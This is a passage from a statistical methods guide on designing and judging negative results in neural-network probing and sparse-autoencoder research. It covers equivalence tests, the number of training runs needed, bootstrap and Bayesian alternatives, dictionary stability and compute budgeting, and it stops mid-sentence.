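To refute a published positive result, a researcher can set the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, a rule that Lakens takes from research on replication. In one example, a study with 21 people per group had reported that exposure to organic food makes moral judgements harsher. The rule gave a margin of 0.384 points on a seven-point scale. A larger replication found a difference of 0.03 points and could reject effects beyond the margin (p = 0.004). A probing study could apply the same rule to a published gain over the floor.

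An equivalence test covers only the method the researcher used, whatever the margin. Carmichael found linear and nonlinear probes equivalent across ten models when their training settings matched. In a separate test of ten models, Carmichael tuned the nonlinear probes' settings, and they beat the linear ones by more than 0.03 on seven models.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the true mean gain is zero, and gains vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The mean of n runs then has a standard error of σ/√n, and the upper bound lies about 1.645 standard errors above the observed mean. A normally distributed mean stays below 0.842 standard errors 80% of the time, so for 80% power we need

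```
(1.645 + 0.842) · σ/√n ≤ δ
n ≥ 2.487² · σ²/δ² ≈ 6.2 σ²/δ²
```

With σ = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, this gives 25 runs. The exact number is 27, because the researcher has to estimate σ from the same runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs.

Other designs need more:

| Claim | Formula | Runs for σ = 0.02, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The gain over a fixed floor is below δ | 6.2 σ²/δ² | 25 |
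| The gain over a fixed floor is between −δ and δ | 8.6 σ²/δ² | 35 |
| Two recipes differ by less than δ in either direction | 17.1 σ²/δ² per recipe | 69 per recipe |

These numbers omit the small-sample correction and assume a true difference of exactly zero, which is the easiest case. If the true gain is 0.005, half of the margin is left, and the first design needs 99 runs instead of 25.

The n in the formula must be the number of units the claim is about. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* averaged three training seeds for each of ten image classes and ran its test on the ten averages, so n was ten. Its conclusion therefore generalises to other classes but is much weaker evidence about other training runs.

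### A comparison that had almost no chance of success

Knopov and Shvai developed their design method after an equivalence test failed in one of Knopov's own studies. The study trained an image model in two ways, with two runs each, and compared how well the resulting models told ordinary images from unusual ones. It measured this by AUROC, the probability that a model rates an unusual image as more unusual than an ordinary one. The two averages differed by 0.006, less than the margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the test could not show that the two methods were equivalent.

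To find out whether this was bad luck, Knopov and Shvai modelled each run's score as

```
score = average for the training method + run effect + item noise

variance of a run's score = σ² + v

σ² = variance between training runs
v  = variance due to the choice of test images
```

They then simulated the experiment with the variation seen in the four runs. With two runs per method, the test would have shown equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical. Reaching 80% power would have taken twelve runs per method, or about 42 if the true difference had been as large as the observed one.

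Twelve is only a rough guide, because two runs per method give a very imprecise estimate of the variance. Given that uncertainty, the required number could be anywhere from four to several thousand.

#### Checks on larger collections

Knopov and Shvai checked their formula on the public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seeds. They repeatedly drew two random groups of twelve networks, so the true difference between the groups was zero, and used the margin for which the formula gives twelve networks per group. The groups passed the equivalence test in 79% of draws. When they shifted one group by the full margin, the groups wrongly passed in about 5% of draws, which is the intended error rate.

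They also applied the formula to the 25 BERTs of Sellam and colleagues, fine-tuned for three language tasks:

| Task | Standard deviation of accuracy between runs | Runs per method for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.002 | 5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.005 | 5 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.061 | 636 |

The formula gives three runs for MNLI, but Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five, because the formula is unreliable below that. All three rows used the same networks and training recipe, so a researcher can't assume that enough runs for one feature will be enough for another.

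Researchers usually estimate σ from a small pilot study, but pilots tend to make the main study too small. When Knopov and Shvai used pilots of five runs per method from the collection of 1,000, the studies that followed had a power of only 60–66% instead of 80%. Most pilots underestimated the variance, partly because they often missed the rare runs that went badly. Using the upper 80% confidence limit of the variance instead of the estimate raised the power to 78–80% but required about 50% more runs.

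All these studies compare the performance of training methods, so applying the design to probes extends it beyond its original use. The researcher would replace each run's accuracy with its probe's gain over the floor. The formula should still apply if the gains form a single cluster, but Knopov and Shvai didn't test it on probe scores.

### What more test items can and can't do

A larger test set is much cheaper than another training run, but it reduces a different part of the error. If R runs all use the same m test items, the standard error of the mean gain is

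```
√( σ_run²/R + σ_item²/m + σ_rest²/(R·m) )

σ_run  = variation between runs
σ_item = variation between items that all runs share
σ_rest = variation between items that differs from run to run
```

Only more runs reduce the first term, and only more items reduce the second. Suppose σ_run is 0.02, σ_item is 0.5 and σ_rest is small enough to ignore. (A σ_item of 0.5 is about what we get if the probe and the floor predictor disagree on a quarter of the items.)

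| Runs | Test items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.024 |
| 25 | 500 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.011 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 50,000 | 0.005 |

With 500 test items, adding twenty runs hardly reduces the standard error. Showing with 80% power that a gain is below 0.01 requires a standard error of about 0.004, which is achievable with 25 runs only if the test set is extremely large.

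The item term matters only for claims that go beyond the test set. If a researcher claims only that the gain is negligible on these items, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, and 25 runs are enough. Knopov and Shvai point out that most benchmark comparisons are of this kind. On SST-2, all 25 BERTs classified the same 82% of the items correctly, so their scores varied less than the size of the test set would suggest. For a claim about that test set, adding the item variance to the formula would have unnecessarily raised the number of runs from 5 to 20.

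### The Multi-Bootstrap

A researcher who wants to generalise to both new runs and new items can use the Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues published together with their 25 BERTs. For probe scores and a fixed floor predictor, it works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row for each training run and one column for each test item. Enter 1 if only the probe is right, −1 if only the floor predictor is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of the table is the mean gain.
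2. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw columns in the same way, and use the same columns for every row.
4. Calculate the average of the new table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of these averages is the upper bound to compare with δ.

If a run has several probe seeds, the researcher averages their results before drawing rows. The researcher draws the same rows for both when comparing two versions of the same runs, such as before and after further training, but draws rows separately for two unrelated sets of runs.

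An example from Sellam and colleagues shows why both kinds of drawing matter. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT. In each, they trained a small classifier on the frozen representations to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely its choices followed the real gender balance of 60 occupations. The two methods differed by 0.064 on this measure:

| What they resampled | p-value |
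|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Leaving out either source of variation understates the uncertainty. In an equivalence test, this would make the interval too narrow and absence too easy to claim.

The Multi-Bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are very few runs. In one set of simulations by Knopov and Shvai, in which the runs varied a lot, its 95% intervals contained the true difference only 84% of the time with two runs per method, but 94–95% of the time with five to eight. For two or three runs, Knopov and Shvai recommend an ordinary t-interval based on one score per run. Intervals from resampling only the items contained the true difference about 53% of the time, however many runs there were.

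Published equivalence tests differ in what they resample. *Learned but Not Read* resampled ten seeds and the test images together. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) resampled only batches of text. They trained five variants of a language model three times each and compared their losses, which measure behaviour. All ten pairs of variants passed at a margin of 0.03.

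That test provides little evidence about new training runs, but the published scores for each run allow a rough check. For the Wide and Deep variants, a t-interval for the difference, based on three runs of each, goes from about 0.0005 to 0.025. The pair would still pass with a margin of 0.03, but not with 0.02.

### What mixed-effects models add

Averaging the probes on each run works well when every run has the same number of probes and the researcher has only one question. Mixed-effects models can handle less tidy data. The simplest one for probe scores is

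```
score of probe k on run r = μ + a_r + e_rk

μ    = average over all runs
a_r  = how far run r lies above or below that average
e_rk = variation between probes on the same run
```

The software estimates how much a_r and e_rk vary, and uses both to calculate the uncertainty of μ. If every run has the same number of probes, the result is essentially the same as averaging each run's probes first. But the model also works when some runs have three probes and others ten, and the researcher can add terms for model size, layer or test item.

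Carmichael used a model of this kind, with a separate a_r for each language model, to test whether the error signal depends on model size. The effect of size had a p-value of 0.285. Treating every probe seed as an independent observation gave a p-value of about 0.001, which would have made an unsupported effect look convincing. Carmichael had only one training run of each model, so the a_r terms combine chance differences between runs with lasting differences between models.

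A mixed-effects model doesn't remove the need for an equivalence test. The p-value of 0.285 doesn't show that size has no effect. To claim that it has none, Carmichael would have to compare a confidence interval for the effect with an equivalence margin. The model also can't make up for a lack of runs, however many probes each run has.

### When an average hides the runs that learned the feature

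Suppose 10% of runs encode a feature strongly, with a gain of 0.30 over the floor. In the other 90%, the gains have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The true mean gain is then 0.03, which is above a margin of 0.02, so an equivalence test should give a false finding of absence at most 5% of the time.

If 10% of runs learn the feature, there is a 35% chance that none of ten runs has it. All ten gains are then close to zero, the upper bound is about 0.006, and the test result wrongly indicates absence. The actual error rate is therefore about 35%. Without the strong runs, the sample mean and standard deviation are both too low, so the researcher can't see the problem in the data. Reducing the error rate below 5% takes at least 29 runs, the same number that the zero-successes bound gives for a share of 10%.

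Knopov and Shvai warn of the same problem when runs fail outright, and advise looking at the individual scores before averaging them. That helps if the sample contains one of the unusual runs. But if none of ten runs learns the feature, we can't tell from their scores whether the recipe never learns it or learns it only rarely.

The choice between a mean and a proportion depends on the claim and on how the runs are likely to vary:

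- **A mean** suits a feature that all runs encode to similar degrees, and a claim about how much of it a typical run encodes.
- **A proportion** suits a feature that runs either learn or don't, and any claim that would be wrong if even a few runs learned it.

The proportion of runs that learn a feature and the average gain across runs need separate tests, because neither result implies the other. If 25 runs all lack the feature, a test on the proportion shows that at most 11% of runs learn it, but it doesn't limit how strongly those runs encode it. A test on the mean can show that the average gain is below 0.01, but only if rare, strong runs are implausible. Unless earlier studies of similar features have found that scores form a single cluster, it is best to report both results, along with the score of every run.

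Averages over test sets or probe seeds can also mislead by hiding differences between them. Knopov compared two training methods on five test sets. The methods' average scores differed by only 0.006, but the difference was 0.028 on one set and −0.012 on another. In Carmichael's study, seven probe seeds on Qwen 2.5 14B averaged 0.214, but four scored about 0.185 and the other three about 0.251.

### Bayesian alternatives

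There are two common Bayesian ways to test a claim of absence, and both combine a prior for the gain with the data.

The region of practical equivalence is the range from −δ to δ. The researcher calculates an interval that contains the true gain with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. The researcher accepts practical absence if the whole interval lies inside the region and rejects it if the whole interval lies outside. If the interval lies only partly inside the region, the result is undecided.

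A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses directly:

```
BF = probability of the data if the gain is zero
     / probability of the data under the alternative
```

The alternative has to say which gains are plausible if the network does encode the feature, and the answer can depend heavily on this. Suppose 25 runs have a mean gain of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the margin is 0.01:

| Method | Result | Conclusion |
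|---|---|---|
| Significance test | p = 0.62 | None about absence |
| Equivalence test, upper bound only | Upper bound of 0.0088 | The gain is below the margin |
| Region of practical equivalence, flat prior | 95% interval from −0.0063 to 0.0103 | Undecided, but only just |
| Bayes factor, alternative with gains of around 0.01 | 1.8 | Hardly any evidence |
| Bayes factor, alternative with gains of around 0.05 | 8.0 | Moderate evidence for zero |

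Both alternatives use a half-normal prior, which allows only positive gains and makes small ones more likely than large ones. The data are fairly strong evidence against a large gain but hardly distinguish a gain of zero from one of 0.01. The region-of-practical-equivalence method is stricter than the equivalence test here because it uses a two-sided 95% interval. With the same flat prior, the probability that the true gain is below 0.01 is 97%.

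*Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) compares these methods on an invented trial of meditation for back pain with 332 patients per group. The groups differed by 1.9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, and the significance test gave p = 0.10. With a margin of 9 mm, the equivalence test and the region of practical equivalence both supported the absence of an effect. The Bayes factor was only 2.95 because it compared zero with effects typical of other psychological treatments, not with the 9 mm margin.

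A Bayes factor measures only how much the data change the odds that the feature is absent, so a researcher has to multiply it by the prior odds to find how likely absence is. If absence seemed four times as likely as the alternative before the trial, a factor of 2.95 makes it about twelve times as likely afterwards.

For most negative results about probes, the equivalence test is easier to defend because readers can compare its interval with their own margin. Bayes factors are more useful when a theory predicts the size of the gain. The region of practical equivalence is a good choice when earlier studies of similar networks provide an informative prior.

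### Testing many layers

Searching many layers for a feature raises the risk of a false positive. Besides testing the best layer on new data, a researcher can correct for the search by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With one test for each of 24 layers, the feature counts as found in a layer only if that layer's p-value is below about 0.002.

To claim that the feature is absent at every layer, the researcher needs all 24 layers to pass the equivalence test. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. If the claim is false, at least one layer has a true gain of δ or more, and that layer passes its test at most 5% of the time, so the chance that all 24 pass is also at most 5%.

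This claim is hard to establish because the combined test has low power. If each layer's test has 80% power and the tests are independent, all 24 will pass only 0.5% of the time, even if the feature is absent everywhere. Getting 80% power for the whole claim requires about 16σ²/δ² runs instead of 6.2σ²/δ². In the example with σ = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, that is 64 runs instead of 25. Scores from neighbouring layers usually rise and fall together, so the number needed lies between the two.

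Separate conclusions about individual layers do need a correction for multiple comparisons. Knopov and Shvai make this point about testing several comparisons at once, and it also applies to a claim such as "absent from layers 3 and 17". If the feature is present at many layers with a gain close to δ, a few of those layers will probably pass the test for absence by chance.

Choosing the best layer and testing it on the same data exaggerates its score. This makes a positive result less reliable but a negative one more cautious, since an exaggerated gain is less likely to fall below the equivalence margin. Another option is to choose each run's best layer on validation data, then do a single equivalence test on the test scores of the chosen layers. This needs far fewer runs than testing every layer, but it supports a narrower claim because noisy validation scores can make the researcher choose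 the wrong layer.

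## Judging a failure to find the feature without labels

To train a probe, a researcher has to name a feature and label examples of it. Other methods learn features from the activations alone, and the researcher looks through the results afterwards. If none of the learned features corresponds to irony, for example, that is weaker evidence that the network doesn't represent irony than a failed probe would be, because the method wasn't trained to find irony specifically.

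### Sparse autoencoders

The most common method of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few parts. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up one direction for each number that isn't zero:

```
z = f(W·h + b)
ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F·d_F + c

f  = a function that sets most entries to zero, for example all but the k largest
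dᵢ = the direction of feature i
F  = the number of features, called the dictionary size or width
```

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make ĥ as close to h as possible. The directions together are called the dictionary. To find out what feature i means, researchers read the texts on which zᵢ is above zero, or have a language model describe what these texts have in common.

The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one dictionary may be feature 9,000 in another. Researchers therefore compare dictionaries using the cosine similarity between feature directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Studies usually count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a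 similarity of about 0.04.

### How far dictionaries agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the two autoencoders' features one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

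Other studies have used easier rules. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared only decoder directions and looked for the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs above 0.7. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used one-to-one matching with the same threshold on a tiny dictionary trained on activations averaged over whole sentences.

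| Study | What the autoencoder rebuilds | Dictionary size | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Activations of Llama 3 8B at single tokens | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Activations of Pythia 160M at single tokens | 32,768 | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini's vectors for whole texts | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini's vectors for whole texts | 4,096 | 87.0% |
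| Peng and colleagues | Gemini's vectors for whole texts | 512 | 91.8% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Sentence averages from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |

The two dictionaries with 32,768 features differ by about 12 percentage points, but we can't tell how much of this is due to the matching rule and how much to the activations. The way of pairing features probably matters little, since Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share when they matched each feature to its nearest neighbour instead. Requiring the encoders to agree as well may matter more.

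In Peng and colleagues' study, which keeps the matching rule and the activations the same, agreement falls as the dictionary gets wider. However, the widest dictionary also allowed twice as many active features, and each figure comes from comparing only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend on Pythia, but some of the GPT-2 results below don't follow it.

High agreement doesn't make a dictionary's omissions more meaningful. Venhoff and colleagues matched 14 of 15 features on average, but a dictionary with 15 features has to leave out almost everything a text is about.

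Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had only the second dictionary could have reported that Pythia has no feature for such citations. Since both autoencoders were trained on the same activations, the difference between them can't come from Pythia.

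#### Agreement that comes from a shared start

Agreement between dictionaries also depends on what varied between the runs. Archetypal autoencoders, which build each direction as a weighted average of typical activation vectors, had seemed unusually stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that in those experiments every run had started from the same dictionary. They repeated the comparison on Pythia 160M, measuring the average distance between matched features, where 0 means identical directions:

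| Autoencoder | Starting dictionary | Distance between runs at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.170 |
| Ordinary | Shared | 0.112 |

An ordinary autoencoder with a shared start was therefore more stable than the archetypal one. When both types started from random dictionaries in a separate experiment, the archetypal runs ended about twice as far apart as the ordinary ones. A shared start is a serious problem for negative results because the runs can all miss the same feature for the same reason.

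Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement if all the activations share a large average vector. Suppose two features are each the sum of this shared vector and a vector of their own, where all three vectors are at right angles and the shared one is 1.6 times as long as each of the others. The features' similarity is then 1.6²/(1.6² + 1), or 0.72, so they count as the same feature although their own vectors are unrelated. Subtracting the average activation before training avoids this.

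### Features that change within a subspace that doesn't

When a feature doesn't reappear in a new dictionary, the dictionary may have lost the information or divided it among its features differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases. They used 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's direction. Several features could match the same direction, but one-to-one matching gave nearly identical results.

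The counts were bimodal. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions tended to mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor". Deleting unstable features degraded the rebuilt activations much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features.

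Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the unstable share from 8% to 5% in GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at the same layer of Pythia 160M.

A small example shows how features can change while the information stays the same. Suppose two dictionaries each use three perpendicular directions to describe the same three-dimensional space:

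| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Dictionary B | (2, −1, 2)/3 | (2, 2, −1)/3 | (−1, 2, 2)/3 |

The highest similarity between a feature in A and one in B is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. But both dictionaries span the same space, and a linear probe could read any direction in it.

Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features captured nearly as much of another dictionary's unstable features as that dictionary's own main directions did. They then reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only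 about a quarter of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a language model arises this way. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of a typical direction's squared length, so evidence that a particular feature lies in the shared subspace should include a comparison with random subspaces of the same size.

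#### The control on a random network

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control that is also useful for probes. Few features were stable and most were unstable across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Yet a language model could write descriptions of these features that accurately predicted where they were active. A convincing description is therefore poorer evidence than reappearance across seeds that training produced the feature, and is poor evidence on its own.

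The control applies to single features. A claim about subspaces needs a separate control, because a random network's activations may also be concentrated in certain directions, and every dictionary would then reproduce those directions.

### Earlier evidence from disentangled representations

Researchers faced the same problem in image models before sparse autoencoders became popular. They wanted disentangled representations, in which each number corresponds to one property of the image, such as an object's colour or size. They hoped to learn these without labels by training a network to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them, with a penalty for dependence between the numbers.

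Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 such models, combining six methods with six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 seeds. They scored every model on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting, and the researchers found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels.

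They also proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement without assumptions about the model and the data. Suppose two independent properties z₁ and z₂ both follow a standard normal distribution. Then the mixtures

```
u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2
```

are also independent and follow the same distribution. The images alone can't show whether z₁ and z₂ or u₁ and u₂ are the real properties. A model that learns the mixtures gets a low score for disentanglement, although a linear probe can recover both properties perfectly. A low score is therefore no evidence that the information is missing.

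An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), still found that hyperparameters and seeds mattered more than the choice of method. Peng and colleagues later worked from different assumptions, namely that every activation vector is an exact sum of a few features from a fixed list, that all combinations of features occur in enough variety, and that small sets of features are never close to redundant. They proved that under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same size can fit the activations exactly with as few active features.

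The proof doesn't contradict the instability that Gerasimov and colleagues found. Any three directions in a plane are redundant, so the 20 features in their artificial plane break one of the proof's conditions. The proof also describes the best possible dictionary, whereas training can settle on many different solutions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another approach, fine-tuning the language model together with the autoencoder to make the features unique. But this changes the network, so it can't show what the original network represented.

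Peng and colleagues also proved that, under similar conditions, a near-optimal dictionary that is too small for all the features still recovers the most common ones. This fits their experiments, in which about 73% of the features in a Gemini dictionary of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to size 131,072. A rare feature may therefore be missing simply because the dictionary was too small to include it.

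### What a missing feature means

Even a common feature can go missing at one width and return at another. Peng and colleagues looked for a feature that is active on words beginning with "a". The table gives the share of words on which the closest feature was active, for four of the possible second letters:

| Dictionary size | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
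| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of these words instead of the general feature. In this effect, called absorption, a specific feature includes part of the general feature's direction, so the general one stays inactive where it should be active. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, so too strict a limit on active features probably caused it.

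"There is no feature for X in this dictionary" therefore supports only a narrow claim: at this width and sparsity, and with this seed, no single learned feature tracks X closely. To find out whether the network represents X, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. **Train a supervised probe on the same activations.** If it finds X and passes the usual checks, the activations contain X, and the missing feature reveals something only about the dictionary.
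2. **Score every feature against labelled examples.** Automatic descriptions can miss a match. Peng and colleagues chose the best feature and activation threshold on half of the examples and tested them on the other half.
3. **Train dictionaries with several seeds, widths and sparsity levels.** Each run needs its own random start. Five seeds at each of three widths would be a reasonable beginning, but a feature that appears in only 5% of dictionaries would still be missing from all fifteen 46% of the time.
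4. **Check whether X is spread over several features.** Train the same kind of probe on the rebuilt activations ĥ. If it finds X there, compare the probe's direction with the subspace spanned by each dictionary's unstable features, and with random subspaces of the same size.
5. **Use a known feature that is about as common as X as a positive control.**

If no single feature tracks X, the two probes determine what the researcher can conclude:

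| Probe on the original activations | Probe on the rebuilt activations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Finds X | Finds X | The dictionary spreads X over several features |
| Finds X | Fails | The dictionary loses X |
| Fails | Fails | Neither these probes nor this dictionary recovers X |

The dictionary can lose X because it never rebuilds the activations perfectly. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the rebuilt activations were missing about 11% of the variance, which could easily include a rare feature.

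When a probe on the original activations also fails, the dictionary's failure usually adds little evidence that the feature is absent. Each dictionary feature's activation is a weighted sum of the network's activations followed by a cut-off, so a linear probe with enough labels should find almost anything that a single dictionary feature can. The dictionary is more useful when labels are scarce, because it learns from unlabelled text and may isolate a rare feature that a probe has too few labelled examples to learn.

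Dictionaries trained on the same network, like probes trained on it with different seeds, provide evidence about only one training run. Even if none of the 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 had contained X, the result would apply only to that one set of weights.

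## Dividing a fixed compute budget and reporting the result

Few researchers have enough compute for many seeds, long runs and large models all at once, so they have to make trade-offs. Suppose a researcher suspects that language models trained with a certain recipe don't represent whether a character in a story is still in the room. Simple inputs, such as the number of words since the character's name, predict this with 60% accuracy (the floor), and the full text allows 90% (the ceiling).

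The researcher has 60 units of computing time. Training a small model for 100,000 steps takes 1 unit, and training a large one takes 10. Probing takes so little time that we can ignore it.

### Four ways to spend 60 units

The table gives the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that learn the feature if no run in the study learns it and the probe never misses it.

| Design | Upper bound | Claim it can support |
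|---|---|---|
| 60 small runs | 4.9% | Fewer than one small run in 20 learns the feature within 100,000 steps |
| 30 small runs of double length | 9.5% | Fewer than one small run in ten learns it within 200,000 steps |
| 30 small runs and 3 large runs | 9.5% (small), 63% (large) | Fewer than one small run in ten learns it within 100,000 steps, and not all large runs do |
| 6 large runs | 39% | Most large runs don't learn it within 100,000 steps |

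The first design has the lowest bound, but it can't detect a feature that needs longer training or a larger model. The next table gives each design's chance of at least one success in four possible situations:

| Situation | 60 small | 30 small, double length | 30 small, 3 large | 6 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run in 20 learns the feature, whatever its size or length | 95% | 79% | 82% | 26% |
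| No run learns it by step 100,000, but 30% of small runs do by step 200,000 | 0% | Over 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Only large models learn it, in half of runs | 0% | 0% | 88% | 98% |
| Only large models learn it, in a fifth of runs | 0% | 0% | 49% | 74% |

The best design therefore depends on which explanation for a failure is most plausible. If similar features usually appear late in training, the compute should go into longer runs. If they appear early but only in larger models, some of the compute should go into training larger models.

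The researcher can probe a run of 200,000 steps at step 100,000 as well as at the end, so it provides a result for both training lengths. Twenty small runs of normal length, ten of double length and two large runs also use 60 units. If all fail, the bounds are 9.5% for small runs at 100,000 steps, 26% for small runs at 200,000 steps and 78% for large runs. Counting the long runs with the short ones at step 100,000 works only if the learning rate at that step is about the same in both. If the learning rate falls towards zero by the planned end of training, a long run at its halfway point isn't equivalent to a finished short one.

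Suppose earlier work suggests that model size matters more than training length here, and the researcher chooses 30 small and 3 large runs. Each of the two bounds has a 5% risk of error, so the researcher can be only 90% confident that both are correct. For 95% confidence in both, the bounds rise to 12% and 71%.

### A pilot to estimate the variance

The researcher counts a run as having learned the feature if its probe beats the floor by at least 10 percentage points. Runs might also encode the feature weakly, so the researcher wants to test whether the average gain of small runs over the floor is below 3 points, a tenth of the headroom. The number of runs needed depends on how much the gain varies between runs, which the researcher can estimate from a pilot.

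Even if gains follow a normal distribution, a pilot of five runs underestimates the variance 59% of the time. In one pilot out of ten, the estimate is at most about a quarter of the true variance, so a main study sized from it has at most about a quarter of the runs it needs.

The same problem is common in medicine. Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, cite a review of published trials in which the planners had underestimated the variation for 80% of the outcomes. They recommend pilots of at least 70 patients, which they consider much more efficient than adjusting the estimate from a small pilot. Seventy training runs would exceed the whole budget here, so adjusting the estimate is more realistic.

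Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, describe how to replace the estimated variance with its upper confidence limit. For the 80% limit, the formula is

```
s_upper² = s² · k / χ²(0.2, k)

s²        = variance in the pilot
k         = number of pilot runs minus 1, for a single group
χ²(0.2,k) = the value that a chi-squared variable with k degrees
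            of freedom falls below 20% of the time
```

Suppose the pilot gives a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Without the adjustment, the equivalence formula for a fixed floor would give nine runs for 80% power. With the adjustment, the number depends on the size of the pilot:

| Pilot runs | Multiplier for the variance | Runs in the main study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 38 | 41 |
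| 5 | 2.4 | 21 | 26 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 16 | 24 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 12 | 32 |

Whitehead's group recommends choosing the pilot size that minimizes the total number of runs. Here, that pilot size is about eight runs, though the formula leaves out a small-sample correction that adds a run or two. The researcher uses the first eight small runs as the pilot, leaving 22 for the equivalence test.

In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai advise against including pilot runs in the final equivalence test, because the number of runs would then depend on the data being tested. The bound for zero successes can still use all 30 small runs, provided the researcher fixed the recipe, the search and the definition of a success before the pilot.

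A pilot with no successes is also weak evidence that successes don't occur. If a tenth of runs learn the feature, all eight runs of a pilot will fail 43% of the time, and the estimated variance will then be too low.

### When to stop early

To test the claim that a recipe never produces the feature, the researcher can train one model at a time and stop at the first clear success, which disproves the claim whatever later runs show. Inspectors checking a batch of goods do something similar. *Multiple Category-Lot Quality Assurance Sampling* calls this semi-curtailed sampling and notes that stopping once the decision is certain doesn't change the error rates. If a tenth of small runs learn the feature, the researcher will need about ten runs on average instead of 30.

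Stopping at the first success biases the estimated success rate upward. If the true rate is 10%, dividing one by the number of runs gives more than 25% on average, because a success in the first or second run gives an estimate of 100% or 50%. To estimate the rate, researchers need new runs, with the number fixed in advance.

A study that uses up its compute budget before its first success can still report an upper bound on the success rate. After 12 failures, the 95% confidence bound is 22%. This bound remains valid even if the researcher checked the result after every run, because it can be too low only after an unlikely series of failures.

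Averages are different. Someone who repeats an equivalence test after every run and stops when it passes has many chances to pass by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this point about interventions on a trained network, where researchers often look at the results after 100, 500 or 1,000 of them. It recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often someone looks. For scores between 0 and 1, its simplest version has a half-width of

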